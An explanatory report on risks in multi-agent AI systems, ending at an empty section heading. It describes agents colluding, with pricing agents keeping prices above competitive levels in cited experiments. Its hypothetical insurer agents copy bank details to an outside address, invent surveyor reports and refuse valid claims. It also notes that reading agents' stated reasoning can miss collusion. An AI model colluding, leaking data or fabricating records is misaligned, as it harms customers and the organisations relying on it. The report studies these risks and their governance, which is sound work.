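# Collusion, insider threat, hallucination and unethical behaviour in multi-agent AI systems, and how they are governed

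## Multi-agent systems and the four risks

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others know or do. Companies use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. As the number of agents grows, they come to interact within a firm, on a platform that several firms share, or on the open internet. People often discuss four risks of these interactions. Collusion is coordination between agents that serves them or their assigned goals at the expense of those the rules protect. An insider threat is the danger that someone or something with legitimate access uses it to harm the organisation. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Unethical behaviour is conduct that breaks a law, a stated policy or a widely held moral norm. Governance covers the measures against these risks and who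 is accountable when those measures fail.

### Agents, principals and controls

An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) with software that lets it plan, act through tools and observe the results in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, makes the loop essential to its definition. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. A fixed chain of prompts is not an agent either, because it cannot try something else when a step goes wrong.

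Several agents can form a system by exchanging messages, sending requests from one program to another, or sharing a file that they can all edit. Two agents that book meetings in the same calendar form a system even if they never message each other. Copies of a single design count as separate agents because each copy has its own context and acts on it.

Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail, and found that most had several agents but had not connected them into systems. Coding tools that send subtasks to worker agents were an exception. In customer service, one agent might pass a query to a specialist, usually only once and with the full context. Much of the evidence on how agents fail together therefore comes from simulations.

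In this report, an agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The word has a second use in the security literature. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, calls every separately addressable participant in the system a principal, including the agents themselves.

A hypothetical insurer settles household claims with four agents. The intake agent reads the claim form, photographs and invoices, and writes a claim file. The assessment agent decides from the file whether the policy covers the loss, and proposes an amount. The approval agent has to compare that proposal with the original documents and the insurer's rules before it signs. The payment agent holds the bank credentials and sends the money. The agents' principal is the insurer, not the policyholder, although many of the rules exist to protect the policyholder.

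A handoff occurs when one agent passes work or information to the next, as when the intake agent gives its file to the assessment agent. Delegation occurs when one agent asks another to act for it, often with different permissions. For instance, the assessment agent cannot see earlier payments to a policyholder, so it asks the payment agent to look them up. A handoff can garble the content. With delegation, the payment agent may also return more than the assessment agent is allowed to see.

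Reid and colleagues also supply a vocabulary for countermeasures, built on a simple causal chain. Some condition of the deployment (a risk factor) makes a particular way of failing (a failure mode) more likely, and the failure has consequences. Suppose the insurer rewards its approval agent for speed, the agent starts signing without opening the documents, and wrong payments go out. Three kinds of measure apply at different points:

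- A prevention control makes the failure less likely. The insurer's software could reject any signature from an approval agent that has not opened the invoices.
- A recovery control detects a failure under way and limits its harm. A nightly comparison of payments with invoices could freeze the payment agent when the two diverge.
- Assurance tests whether the controls themselves work. A tester could plant fifty false claims and count how many get through.

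An insurer that skips the test with planted claims does not know how well its controls work. All three measures also need agent identities and logs, because without them nobody can tell which agent signed.

Risk managers also distinguish a failure mode from a risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines a risk as a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. By that definition, collusion becomes a risk only once someone has considered how likely it is and how severe its consequences would be. In everyday usage, all four failure modes are commonly called risks even without that assessment.

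### Four names that overlap

All four could appear in the insurer's claims department:

- **Collusion:** the assessment agent sends the approval agent only files that are quick to close, the approval agent signs them unread, and both meet their targets at the expense of the insurer and its customers.
- **Insider threat:** the payment agent, which needs policyholders' bank details for its work, copies them to an outside address.
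- **Hallucination:** the intake agent records that a police report confirms the burglary, there is no police report, and the assessment agent relies on the entry.
- **Unethical behaviour:** the assessment agent, under a target for lower payouts, refuses valid claims from people who seldom appeal.

The four risks can overlap because each is defined by a different kind of feature. Collusion is a relation between agents, so it takes at least two. An insider threat depends on an agent's access, and one agent is enough. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, whether or not anybody acts on it. Unethical behaviour is a breach of a norm, whoever commits it and by whatever means.

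A single event can therefore fall into several risk categories. Suppose the assessment agent writes that a surveyor found old damp in the house, although no surveyor visited. The approval agent signs without checking, as it has done for weeks under the tacit exchange just described, and a policyholder with a valid claim is refused payment. The damp report is a hallucination, the exchange of easy files for easy signatures is collusion, and the refusal breaks the insurance contract. If the assessment agent had also used its access to delete photographs that contradicted its report, the refusal would also be an insider case.

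A single incident can involve more than one of the four risks, so the four counts in an incident register may add up to more than the number of incidents. A control bought to address one risk can also leave the others in place. Checking that the surveyor's visit took place would have protected this policyholder, but the approval agent would have kept signing files without reading them.

Other published lists group the risks differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three modes, based on the agents' goals and what people want of the system. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, from information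 asymmetries to multi-agent security, and warn that these may overlap and may not be complete.

*Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, February 2025) lists hallucination, collusion, data poisoning and jailbreaking, and cyber threats. Data poisoning corrupts the information that a model learns from or looks up, and jailbreaking uses prompts to get a model to break its safety rules. Neither publication names all four risks discussed here.

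| Risk | Hammond and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Yes, as a failure mode | Yes |
| Insider threat | No; multi-agent security comes nearest | No; jailbreaking and cyber threats come nearest |
| Hallucination | No; error propagation comes nearest | Yes |
| Unethical behaviour | No; "undesirable dispositions" come nearest | No |

The middle column has gaps because Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. A single model can hallucinate, and a single agent can misuse its access or break a norm. Of the four risks, only collusion by definition requires more than one agent. For the other three, the multi-agent question is whether other agents spread the false statement, widen the access or make the breach more likely.

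Classifications can change even within one group of researchers. By October 2025, in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu and colleagues had moved hallucination from the list of threats to a discussion of conflicts between agents. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), a survey, discusses it under "Ethical Risk and Safety". The meaning of "collusion" also varies. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of security and risk management, it covers agents that put consensus above critical evaluation and so reinforce each other's mistakes. This report calls that shared error, not collusion, because the agents need not gain anything from it. Two figures for "collusion" are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same thing.

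### Why safe agents need not make a safe system

The risk in a multi-agent system can come entirely from combining the agents. Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They hold that this is true even when a single organisation controls every agent.

Suppose the insurer runs three copies of its payment agent, one each for water damage, theft and storm claims. Each copy may pay a policyholder up to 50 dollars in goodwill without approval. Company policy caps goodwill at 100 dollars per policyholder per quarter.

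1. An agent is safe if it always stays within the limits that apply to it individually.
2. Each copy is safe in this sense, since it never pays a policyholder more than 50 dollars in a quarter.
3. The insurer has a further rule about the copies together: their payments to one policyholder may not exceed 100 dollars.
4. No copy's own limit depends on what the other two have paid.
5. So all three may pay 50 dollars to the same person. The total is 150 dollars, and the system has broken the cap although every agent in it was safe.

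In general, if *n* agents may each pay up to *L*, their individual limits guarantee that total payments stay within a shared cap *C* only when *n* × *L* is no greater than *C*. The insurer could lower each limit to 33 dollars, but that would block a proper payment of 50 dollars by one copy to a customer who had received nothing else. A fourth copy with the same limit would also bring the possible total to 132 dollars, so whether the first three copies remain safe depends on how many more the insurer adds later.

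If the three payments were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 50 dollars, their total would exceed the 100-dollar cap one time in six. But agents with a target for customer satisfaction will mostly choose payments near the top of that range, so they will exceed the cap more often.

Premise 1 is the most open to challenge, because a critic can reply that a truly safe agent would have asked what the others had paid. That is a reasonable use of the word, but "safe" then describes how an agent behaves among particular other agents, with particular information. Nobody can establish that by testing the agent alone, so the practical conclusion still holds.

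The inference can also fail when agents follow incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian drivers do. Either rule works well among drivers who share it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5, and conventions that were bound to clash, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a pair of agents can fail even when neither is defective. According to the same report, agents that faithfully serve their own principals can also end up in conflict if those principals want incompatible things.

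Yang and colleagues propose testing how much the interaction between agents contributed to a security failure by removing the link between them and checking whether the failure changes. If it stays the same, the system inherited it from one agent. If it becomes rarer or milder, the interaction had amplified it. If it disappears, the combination of agents had produced it, as with the insurer's cap. This test is ill-suited to collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between the agents. Such cases need comparisons that keep the relation and vary something else.

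### When an interaction counts as a cause

A company investigating a broken rule needs something it can apply to its own records. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, a study published in October 2026 by researchers mostly at Microsoft, offer a definition for this purpose. An interaction failure is a material breach of an organisation's rule to which the interaction between agents contributed. The study first fixes the operation in question, such as goodwill payments, and the property that the operation must preserve, such as the cap. It then asks of each recorded run whether the property still holds at the relevant point. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the run stays unassessed. Four criteria have to be met:

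- **R1, boundary:** there is an identifiable point where agents' roles or pieces of work meet, such as a handoff, a delegation, a review or a shared action.
- **R2, contribution:** that meeting point introduced the breach, amplified it, authorised it, or let it through in a way that mattered.
- **R3, material effect:** the organisation's rule no longer holds at the point where it counts.
- **R4, evidence:** specific steps in the record connect the meeting point to the effect.

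Many classifications depend on R2, which asks whether the interaction contributed to the failure. If an intake agent invents a repair cost and the next agent copies it exactly, along with its source and caveats, the failure belongs to the intake agent because the second agent only passed the figure on. If a form marks the figure as verified, or an approval relies on it, the interaction has contributed. R3 excludes near misses. In three of the study's runs, a specialist agent gave restricted data to an assistant agent, which did not pass the data on to the employee who had asked. Ma and colleagues record those runs as a faulty process that a later step intercepted, not as interaction failures.

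In one of Ma and colleagues' borderline cases, three payments to a customer had already reached the total cap of 40 dollars when the billing agent read the total and paid another 10. Another agent then read the new total and paid 15, bringing it to 65. Each payment was within the individual limit of 20 dollars. Ma and colleagues count this as an interaction failure, even though the agents had seen the ledger, because the breach arose from payments across several roles. That seems right, but agents that see the running total and pay anyway are hardly the safe agents that the safe-agents argument describes. Such runs therefore show that the failure occurs, but not that safe agents caused it.

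The experiments use five simulated workflows:

- service agents compensate a customer under a shared cap;
- a reviewer assesses a colleague's explanation of a system outage;
- a discount request passes through six roles on its way to an email;
- an assistant asks a specialist with wider access for information;
- a coordinating agent chooses who will review a contract.

Ma and colleagues ran each workflow with ten model implementations, using a common list of ten models from seven vendors with a few substitutions. The 1,158 runs comprise 1,020 in the main experiments, 48 in a supplementary test of the effect of rank and power, and 90 baseline runs in which models worked alone to review contracts. Software scored whatever it could read directly, such as a payment ledger, and a fixed language model judged the meaning of texts where necessary. Task completion was measured separately, since a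 conversation can satisfy the customer and still break the cap.

No workflow needed an outsider to inject instructions, though the customer in the compensation workflow did seek money while concealing earlier payments. The failures occurred with all ten implementations in four of the five workflows, which is good evidence that they are not specific to one vendor's model. The rates are not reliable estimates of how often these failures occur in real companies, because the researchers designed the workflows to elicit them and ran each model only 6 to 24 times per workflow in the main comparison.

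### Is it only bad workflow design?

An experienced systems designer may find this unsurprising, because the insurer set a cap but built nothing to enforce it. On this view, the three payment agents only need a shared ledger that rejects any payment that would exceed the $100 cap, and there is no need to describe the problem as a new kind of risk.

Ma and colleagues had put their cap in an employee handbook, and no tool enforced it. After they repaired the workflow, the cap held in all 20 new runs. Across the five repaired workflows, the original failure came back in only 3 of 100 runs, although they tested each repair with just one model implementation. These results support building the ledger where a company can.

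Still, the objection supports the main point. If changing the workflow fixes the problem, then safety was a property of the workflow, and certifying each agent separately would not have revealed the defect. The choice of model may also matter. In the same unrepaired workflow, some models broke the cap in two of six runs and others in all six, though so few runs allow only a rough comparison.

The designer must also know which rule to protect, because a ledger protects only the totals that someone thought to record. After the repairs, an automated auditor flagged 30 of the 100 new runs for problems other than the one the researchers had tried to fix. On closer examination, 14 of these runs had related interaction problems, 14 had ordinary operational errors, and 2 remained unproven.

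Redesign also requires someone with authority over the whole workflow. The insurer has that authority over its own four agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much governance the agents share. Once agents from several organisations interact, no single deployer can change the whole system. Agents that set prices for competing firms do not even share a workflow that could be redesigned.

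## Collusion between agents that set prices

Two shops sell rival coffee machines online, and each uses an AI agent to set its price. The agents exchange no messages, but each can see the other shop's public price. Within a few weeks, both prices are well above the competitive level, and they stay there. Both agents have earned the extra profit their owners wanted at the expense of the customers whom competition rules protect, so the case fits most of the definition of collusion. It is harder to say whether the agents meet the definition's requirement of "coordination", since they never communicated.

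### Coordination without messages

The two agents coordinate if each sets its price based on how the other responds. Suppose the first agent keeps its price at $190 because the second has matched every cut within a day, leaving both shops with less profit, and the second keeps its price up for the same reason. This is tacit collusion, in which the agents' responses to each other sustain the high price without an agreement.

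In an explicit agreement, agents would exchange proposals or promises. For example, one might offer to keep its price at $190 if the other does the same. Agents may well do this when they can communicate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude.

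Some coordination is welcome. If the two shops' delivery agents share a van to the same suburb, both shops save money and the parcels arrive no later. This is ordinary cooperation because it leaves nobody the rules protect worse off.

Agents may also set similar prices without coordinating. Two copies of one model with the same cost and sales figures may choose the same price because they process the same information in the same way. Customers might pay as much as they would under collusion, but neither agent's price depends on the other's reaction. An investigator can test for this by changing one agent's price while keeping both in the market. If the second agent reacts in a way that makes a price cut unprofitable for the first, their responses are keeping the price high. If the second agent would have charged the same anyway, the prices match only because the agents are alike. Price records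 alone are rarely enough to distinguish the two cases, because a rise in the wholesale cost of coffee machines also moves both prices together.

The shops' agents therefore collude if their responses keep the prices high, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Fish and colleagues use a broader term, "algorithmic collusion", for any case in which learning algorithms produce prices or profits above the competitive level without human design. This includes an agent that charges too much because it is bad at pricing, so a high price in their experiments is evidence of tacit collusion but not proof.

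### When a high price is worth keeping

Economists study tacit collusion as a repeated game, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. With two sellers, each earns *C* per round while both keep prices high and *N* while both compete. A seller that undercuts a rival whose price is still high earns *D* in that round. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the present value of a dollar earned one round later. It is low if the seller is impatient or if the market may soon close.

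Suppose each agent keeps its price high as long as the other does, but charges the competitive price forever once either one cuts its price.

1. A seller that keeps its price high earns *C* in every round, which is worth *C* / (1 − *δ*) today.
2. A seller that undercuts earns *D* once and *N* afterwards, which is worth *D* + *δN* / (1 − *δ*).
3. Keeping the price high is at least as good if *C* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *D* + *δN* / (1 − *δ*).
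4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) gives *C* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*D* + *δN*.
5. Solving for the discount factor gives *δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

If undercutting earns 15, collusion 10 and competition 5, the threshold is (15 − 10) / (15 − 5), or 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the price high and undercutting are both worth 20. At 0.8, keeping the price high is worth 50 and undercutting 35. At 0.3, keeping the price high is worth about 14 and undercutting about 17.

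The discount factor applies to one pricing round, so fast repricing makes the condition easier to meet. A shop that values next year's dollar at 90 cents values tomorrow's at more than 99.9 cents. If its agent changes prices daily and the rival's agent notices a cut the next day, the shop will hardly ever be impatient enough to break the arrangement.

If the condition holds, collusion can last once it exists, but competing in every round is also stable. The algebra does not show how two agents that cannot talk would arrive at the high price. If both knew which round was the last, each would want to undercut in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether agents based on language models end up with high prices.

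### The original experiment

Earlier work had shown that simpler learning programs could reach high prices in a simulated market, but only after long and costly training. Fish and colleagues asked whether language models, which are already trained, would reach high prices faster. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

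Two firms sold similar products over 300 rounds, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. In every round, each agent received both firms' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, its cost per unit, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer. The agents could affect each other only through prices.

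Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. One, here called the profit prompt, also included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, included the statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither referred to collusion or retaliation. Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, with both firms using the same one, and averaged the results from the last 50 rounds.

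They compared the results with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone in a single round. The monopoly benchmark is the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. With a cost of 1 per unit, the first is 1.473 and the second 1.925. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives them from the two formulas

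competitive price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − *s*)

monopoly price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2*s*)

where *s* is one firm's share of all potential customers at that price, and 0.25 reflects how different the two products seem to customers. A competing firm can win customers both from its rival and from those who buy nothing, who together make up 1 − *s*. An owner of both firms gains nothing by moving customers from one to the other, so only the people who buy nothing count, and they make up 1 − 2*s*. At the competitive price about 6 percent of potential customers buy nothing. At the monopoly price about 27 percent do.

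In this market, each firm earns 22.3 per round at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price of 1.925. If its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm's best undercut is a price of about 1.66, which earns 41.2. The threshold for tacit collusion is therefore (41.2 − 33.8) / (41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. An agent that gives next round's profit at least half the weight of this round's could sustain the full monopoly price, if its rival's punishment were as harsh and lasting as the rule assumes.

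Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.689, almost halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly price. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices and to total profits close to the monopoly level. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues varied demand at random, gave one firm a better product or paired agents with different prompts.

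### Newer models, weaker and stronger effects

In September 2026 Garra reported a reproduction with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market, prompts and number of runs. Prices exceeded the competitive benchmark in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 percent with the undercutting prompt. They exceeded the monopoly benchmark in one of the 21 runs with the profit prompt and in none with the undercutting prompt. The wording of the prompt still affected prices, but most of the effect on the price level did not recur. With the undercutting prompt, DeepSeek's average price was below the competitive benchmark.

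The problem also appeared with a newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. They describe that average as about halfway between the two, which fits the median of 1.72 better. Average profit was only 43 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

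Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in the same kind of market and scored their profits from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.37. Five of the six smaller open models scored below zero, meaning they priced so badly that they earned less than the competitive level. With three sellers, the scores of the three commercial models fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. Each score is an average of six runs that varied considerably, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the difference between the commercial models and most of the others.

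These results give little reason to expect that better models will stop setting high prices. The more capable models in Lee and Park's comparison were better at making money, and sellers in a market with few sellers can make money by avoiding competition. Lee and Park also conclude that someone who reads the agents' stated reasoning can miss collusion, because an agent may accurately describe how it sets its price while keeping that price above the competitive level.

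### Tacit collusion or poor pricing?

Fish and colleagues have good evidence that the prospect of retaliation influences GPT-4's prices. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because the plans might not have affected prices, they went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set the next price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

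The agents' punishments were much weaker than the rule in the repeated game requires. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price fell by 10 cents, the agent's next price fell by about 1 cent. With the undercutting prompt, it fell by about a fifth of a cent. Responses this small would not make a large price cut unprofitable. However, these figures are averages over ordinary fluctuations late in the runs, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a dramatic cut.

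Garra's reproduction also complicates the link between punishment and price. The GPT-4 agents that charged more also responded more strongly to their rivals, but the DeepSeek agents that charged more responded less strongly. For DeepSeek, the coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.077 with the profit prompt, which led to higher prices, and 0.165 with the undercutting prompt. If retaliation alone kept prices up, the agents that responded more strongly should have charged more.

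Some of the behaviour looks like error. A few GPT-4 runs ended with prices above the monopoly level, where both firms would have earned more by charging less. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt, the first charged more and earned less. Its price was lower than when both agents had the profit prompt, but not low enough to stop the rival from profiting.

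They also told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction. Impatient sellers should undercut more, but a perfectly rational colluder could have followed the instruction without changing its price. A preference for earlier profit is compatible with a discount factor of 0.99, and the threshold for sustaining collusion in this market is about 0.39. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents were weighing future punishment.

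The high prices are probably due partly to tacit collusion and partly to poor pricing, in proportions that differ between models. The distinction hardly matters to customers, but it affects which remedies can work, because the threat of penalties can only influence an agent that adjusts its price when its profits change.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. The simplest was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might trigger penalties, although none ever followed.

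The second remedy reduced the profits that the agents saw. A program estimated the chance of detection from how far average prices had been above the competitive level over the last 25 rounds, and raised the estimate when prices rose suddenly. It also kept a balance for each firm, which grew with the size of the overcharge and the number of units sold, and faded over time. Each round, it multiplied the chance of detection by the firm's balance and subtracted the result from the firm's reported profit. Nobody told the agents about the formula. Garra borrowed the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model of a cartel, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that the cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not change it.

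The formula makes the monopoly price less profitable than competing. Two firms that stayed at 1.925 would each face a deduction of about 16 per round in the long run, leaving about 17 of their 34 in profit, whereas each could earn 22 by competing. The monopoly price would therefore not be worth keeping, however patient the firms were. The formula barely penalises a small overcharge. At 1.563, a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the deduction is about 0.1 from a profit of 26.

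The third remedy added a third seller that drew its price at random from a narrow range around the old competitive price. Its presence lowers the competitive benchmark for the other two to 1.389. Garra ran each combination seven times.

| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive benchmark | Runs above benchmark, profit prompt | Runs above benchmark, undercutting prompt |
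|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| New entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Under the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, but six of the seven runs stayed above the benchmark. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly higher with the warning, and the number of runs above the benchmark rose from two to four. With seven runs, these increases may be due to chance, but they are a reason to test such a warning before relying on it.

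Deducting expected damages brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive price. The remaining overcharge of 0.035 may persist because the formula deducts almost nothing for overcharges that small. A stricter formula might remove it but would also penalise more innocent price fluctuation.

The entrant lowered prices most, but it was unusual because its price did not depend on what the others did, so they could not punish it for a low price or reward it for a high one. A real entrant might well use its own pricing agent. In Lee and Park's three-seller markets, where every seller was a language model, the commercial models still earned more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park's models and prompts differ from Garra's, but the comparison suggests that an authority should not count on a third seller to restore competition if its agent can learn to follow the other two.

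### Enforced and merely stated rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two firms could each make two products. The risk was that they would divide the market, with each firm taking one product and largely leaving the other to its rival.

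The experiment repeats a setting from 2024 in which Lin and colleagues found that the agents divided the market without communicating. Each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 and the other at 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. In all ten reported runs of that setting, each firm effectively took over the market for the product it could make more cheaply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. They ran 90 markets under each of three regimes:

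- no rules against collusion;
- a fixed text in the prompt that forbade collusion and market division;
- enforcement by software that watched quantities and market shares, issued warnings, took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit as a fine, and could suspend a firm.

Each market received a grade from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much firm specialisation and product concentration exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium. The average grade was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of markets without rules, 44.4 percent with the written ban and 5.6 percent with enforcement. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the written ban (3.60) than without rules (2.93).

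The software imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 markets, and issued 427 fines and 303 warnings in total, so enforcement did not work by its presence alone. For sanctions to work as intended, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the probability that a violation triggers a sanction, times the expected size of the sanction, must be at least the extra profit from collusion. With the earlier profits of 10 and 5, the extra profit is 5 per round. If the software catches one violation in four, the sanction must be at least 20. The sanction and the extra profit must cover the same period, so a firm that colludes for ten rounds before anyone checks would have to face a sanction of at least 200.

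This is good evidence that an enforced rule changes what agents do and that a stated rule may not, but it is weaker evidence that customers benefit. The software fined firms for specialisation and concentration, and the grades measure the same two things, so agents may have learned to avoid those signs in particular. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines.

Specialisation also does not necessarily mean high prices. Lin and colleagues often saw the cheaper producer make about 80 units of a product and its rival about 5. Under their demand formula, 85 units would sell at a price of 57.5. This is lower than the price of 63.3 in the competitive equilibrium, where the firms would make about 47 and 27 units. A regulator who copied this scheme would therefore benefit from measuring prices too.

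The study also compared pairs of the same model with mixed pairs. Without rules, same-model pairs had average grades of 2.80 to 3.20, and mixed pairs had 2.93 to 3.60. If market division came only from identical models making identical choices, the mixed pairs should have shown less of it. Requiring competitors to buy their agents from different vendors would probably not have helped here.

### What competition law requires

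Courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally look for an agreement between competitors or some other contact that replaces independent decisions. Tacit collusion involves neither. In the coffee machine example, the shops chose their agents separately, and the agents only watched public prices.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough for a claim under that section. A plaintiff must also allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

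The best-known American case on pricing software, against RealPage, involved much more than parallel prices. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, the company agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, to train its models on such data only if it was at least twelve months old, and to accept a monitor. These terms address the pooling of confidential data through a shared adviser, whereas Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices using only each other's visible prices and their own sales.

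California has gone further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The definition covers public as well as confidential data, so two shops that rent the same pricing agent could fall within it. But the law prohibits using such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy or similar combination, or where someone coerces another to adopt the recommended price. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, though the plaintiff must still prove the combination or coercion.

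Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, but it requires some knowing cooperation. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove such cooperation only if there is no other plausible explanation. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm cannot escape liability because an algorithm set its prices, but this does not settle whether adapting to a rival's visible price is unlawful.

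The Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition for the United Kingdom. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller that had agreed with a competitor not to undercut it. People made the agreement and used repricing software to carry it out. The authority's power to investigate markets under the Enterprise Act 2002 fits tacit collusion better, because it can impose remedies where some feature of a market harms competition, without finding that any firm broke the law.

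Prosecutors have begun to ask what companies know about their pricing software. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said "'The model did it' is not compliance" when speaking about whether a company has a serious compliance programme. His remark does not turn parallel pricing into an agreement, but it makes ignorance a poor defence once there is other evidence of an agreement.

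### Liability for the outcome

Even if nobody agreed to anything, a legislature could make firms liable when their agents keep prices well above the competitive level for a long time, whatever the reason.

One argument for this is that customers lose the same amount whether the sellers met to fix prices or their agents learned to match them. Another is that sellers can cause this harm without intending it. Fish and colleagues describe an honest merchant who asks a chatbot whether using it would lead to collusion. GPT-4 answered that it would not, although agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices in the experiment. An investigator looking for bad intentions would find none in this merchant, but the merchant chose the agent and its instructions and could have tested both. Liability would give the merchant a reason to do so. Garra's expected damages are a small model of such a rule. The deduction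 depended only on prices and sales, and the damages worked on agents that had no information about the rule.

The main objection is that such a rule would punish lawful parallel pricing. Sellers in the same market pay similar costs, serve the same customers and watch each other's prices, so their prices move together even when they compete hard. For example, one warning sign used by the software in the Cournot study was that firms changed their quantities in the same direction at the same time, which a rise in the price of a shared raw material could also cause.

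Courts would also need to know the competitive price, which is far harder to determine in a real market than in a simulated one. If a regulator studying the market in Fish and colleagues' experiment estimated the cost per unit at 0.95 instead of the true 1, it would calculate a competitive price of about 1.427. Two firms charging the true competitive price of 1.473 would then seem to be overcharging by 3 percent. Costs and demand in real markets are uncertain by more than that.

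The American antitrust scholar Donald Turner made an older version of the objection in 1962. He argued that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price, because any rational seller takes them into account. This argument is somewhat weaker now that firms delegate pricing to agents, because a firm can change an agent's prompt. In both the GPT-4 and the DeepSeek experiments, the sentence about selling more at a lower price led to significantly lower prices. A firm can therefore obey a duty to test and correct its agent's instructions.

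In most real markets, the benchmark still seems too uncertain to justify automatic damages, but persistently high prices could be a reason to investigate. In *Developing competition law for collusion by autonomous artificial agents* (2018), Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, so that nobody would need to prove an agreement. An authority could test language models for such properties. It could require a firm to keep its agent's instructions, notes and market data, and then rerun the agent with a lower rival price to see whether it retaliates. A firm whose agent had only followed rising costs could use the same test to clear itself.

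## Collusion between agents that check each other's work

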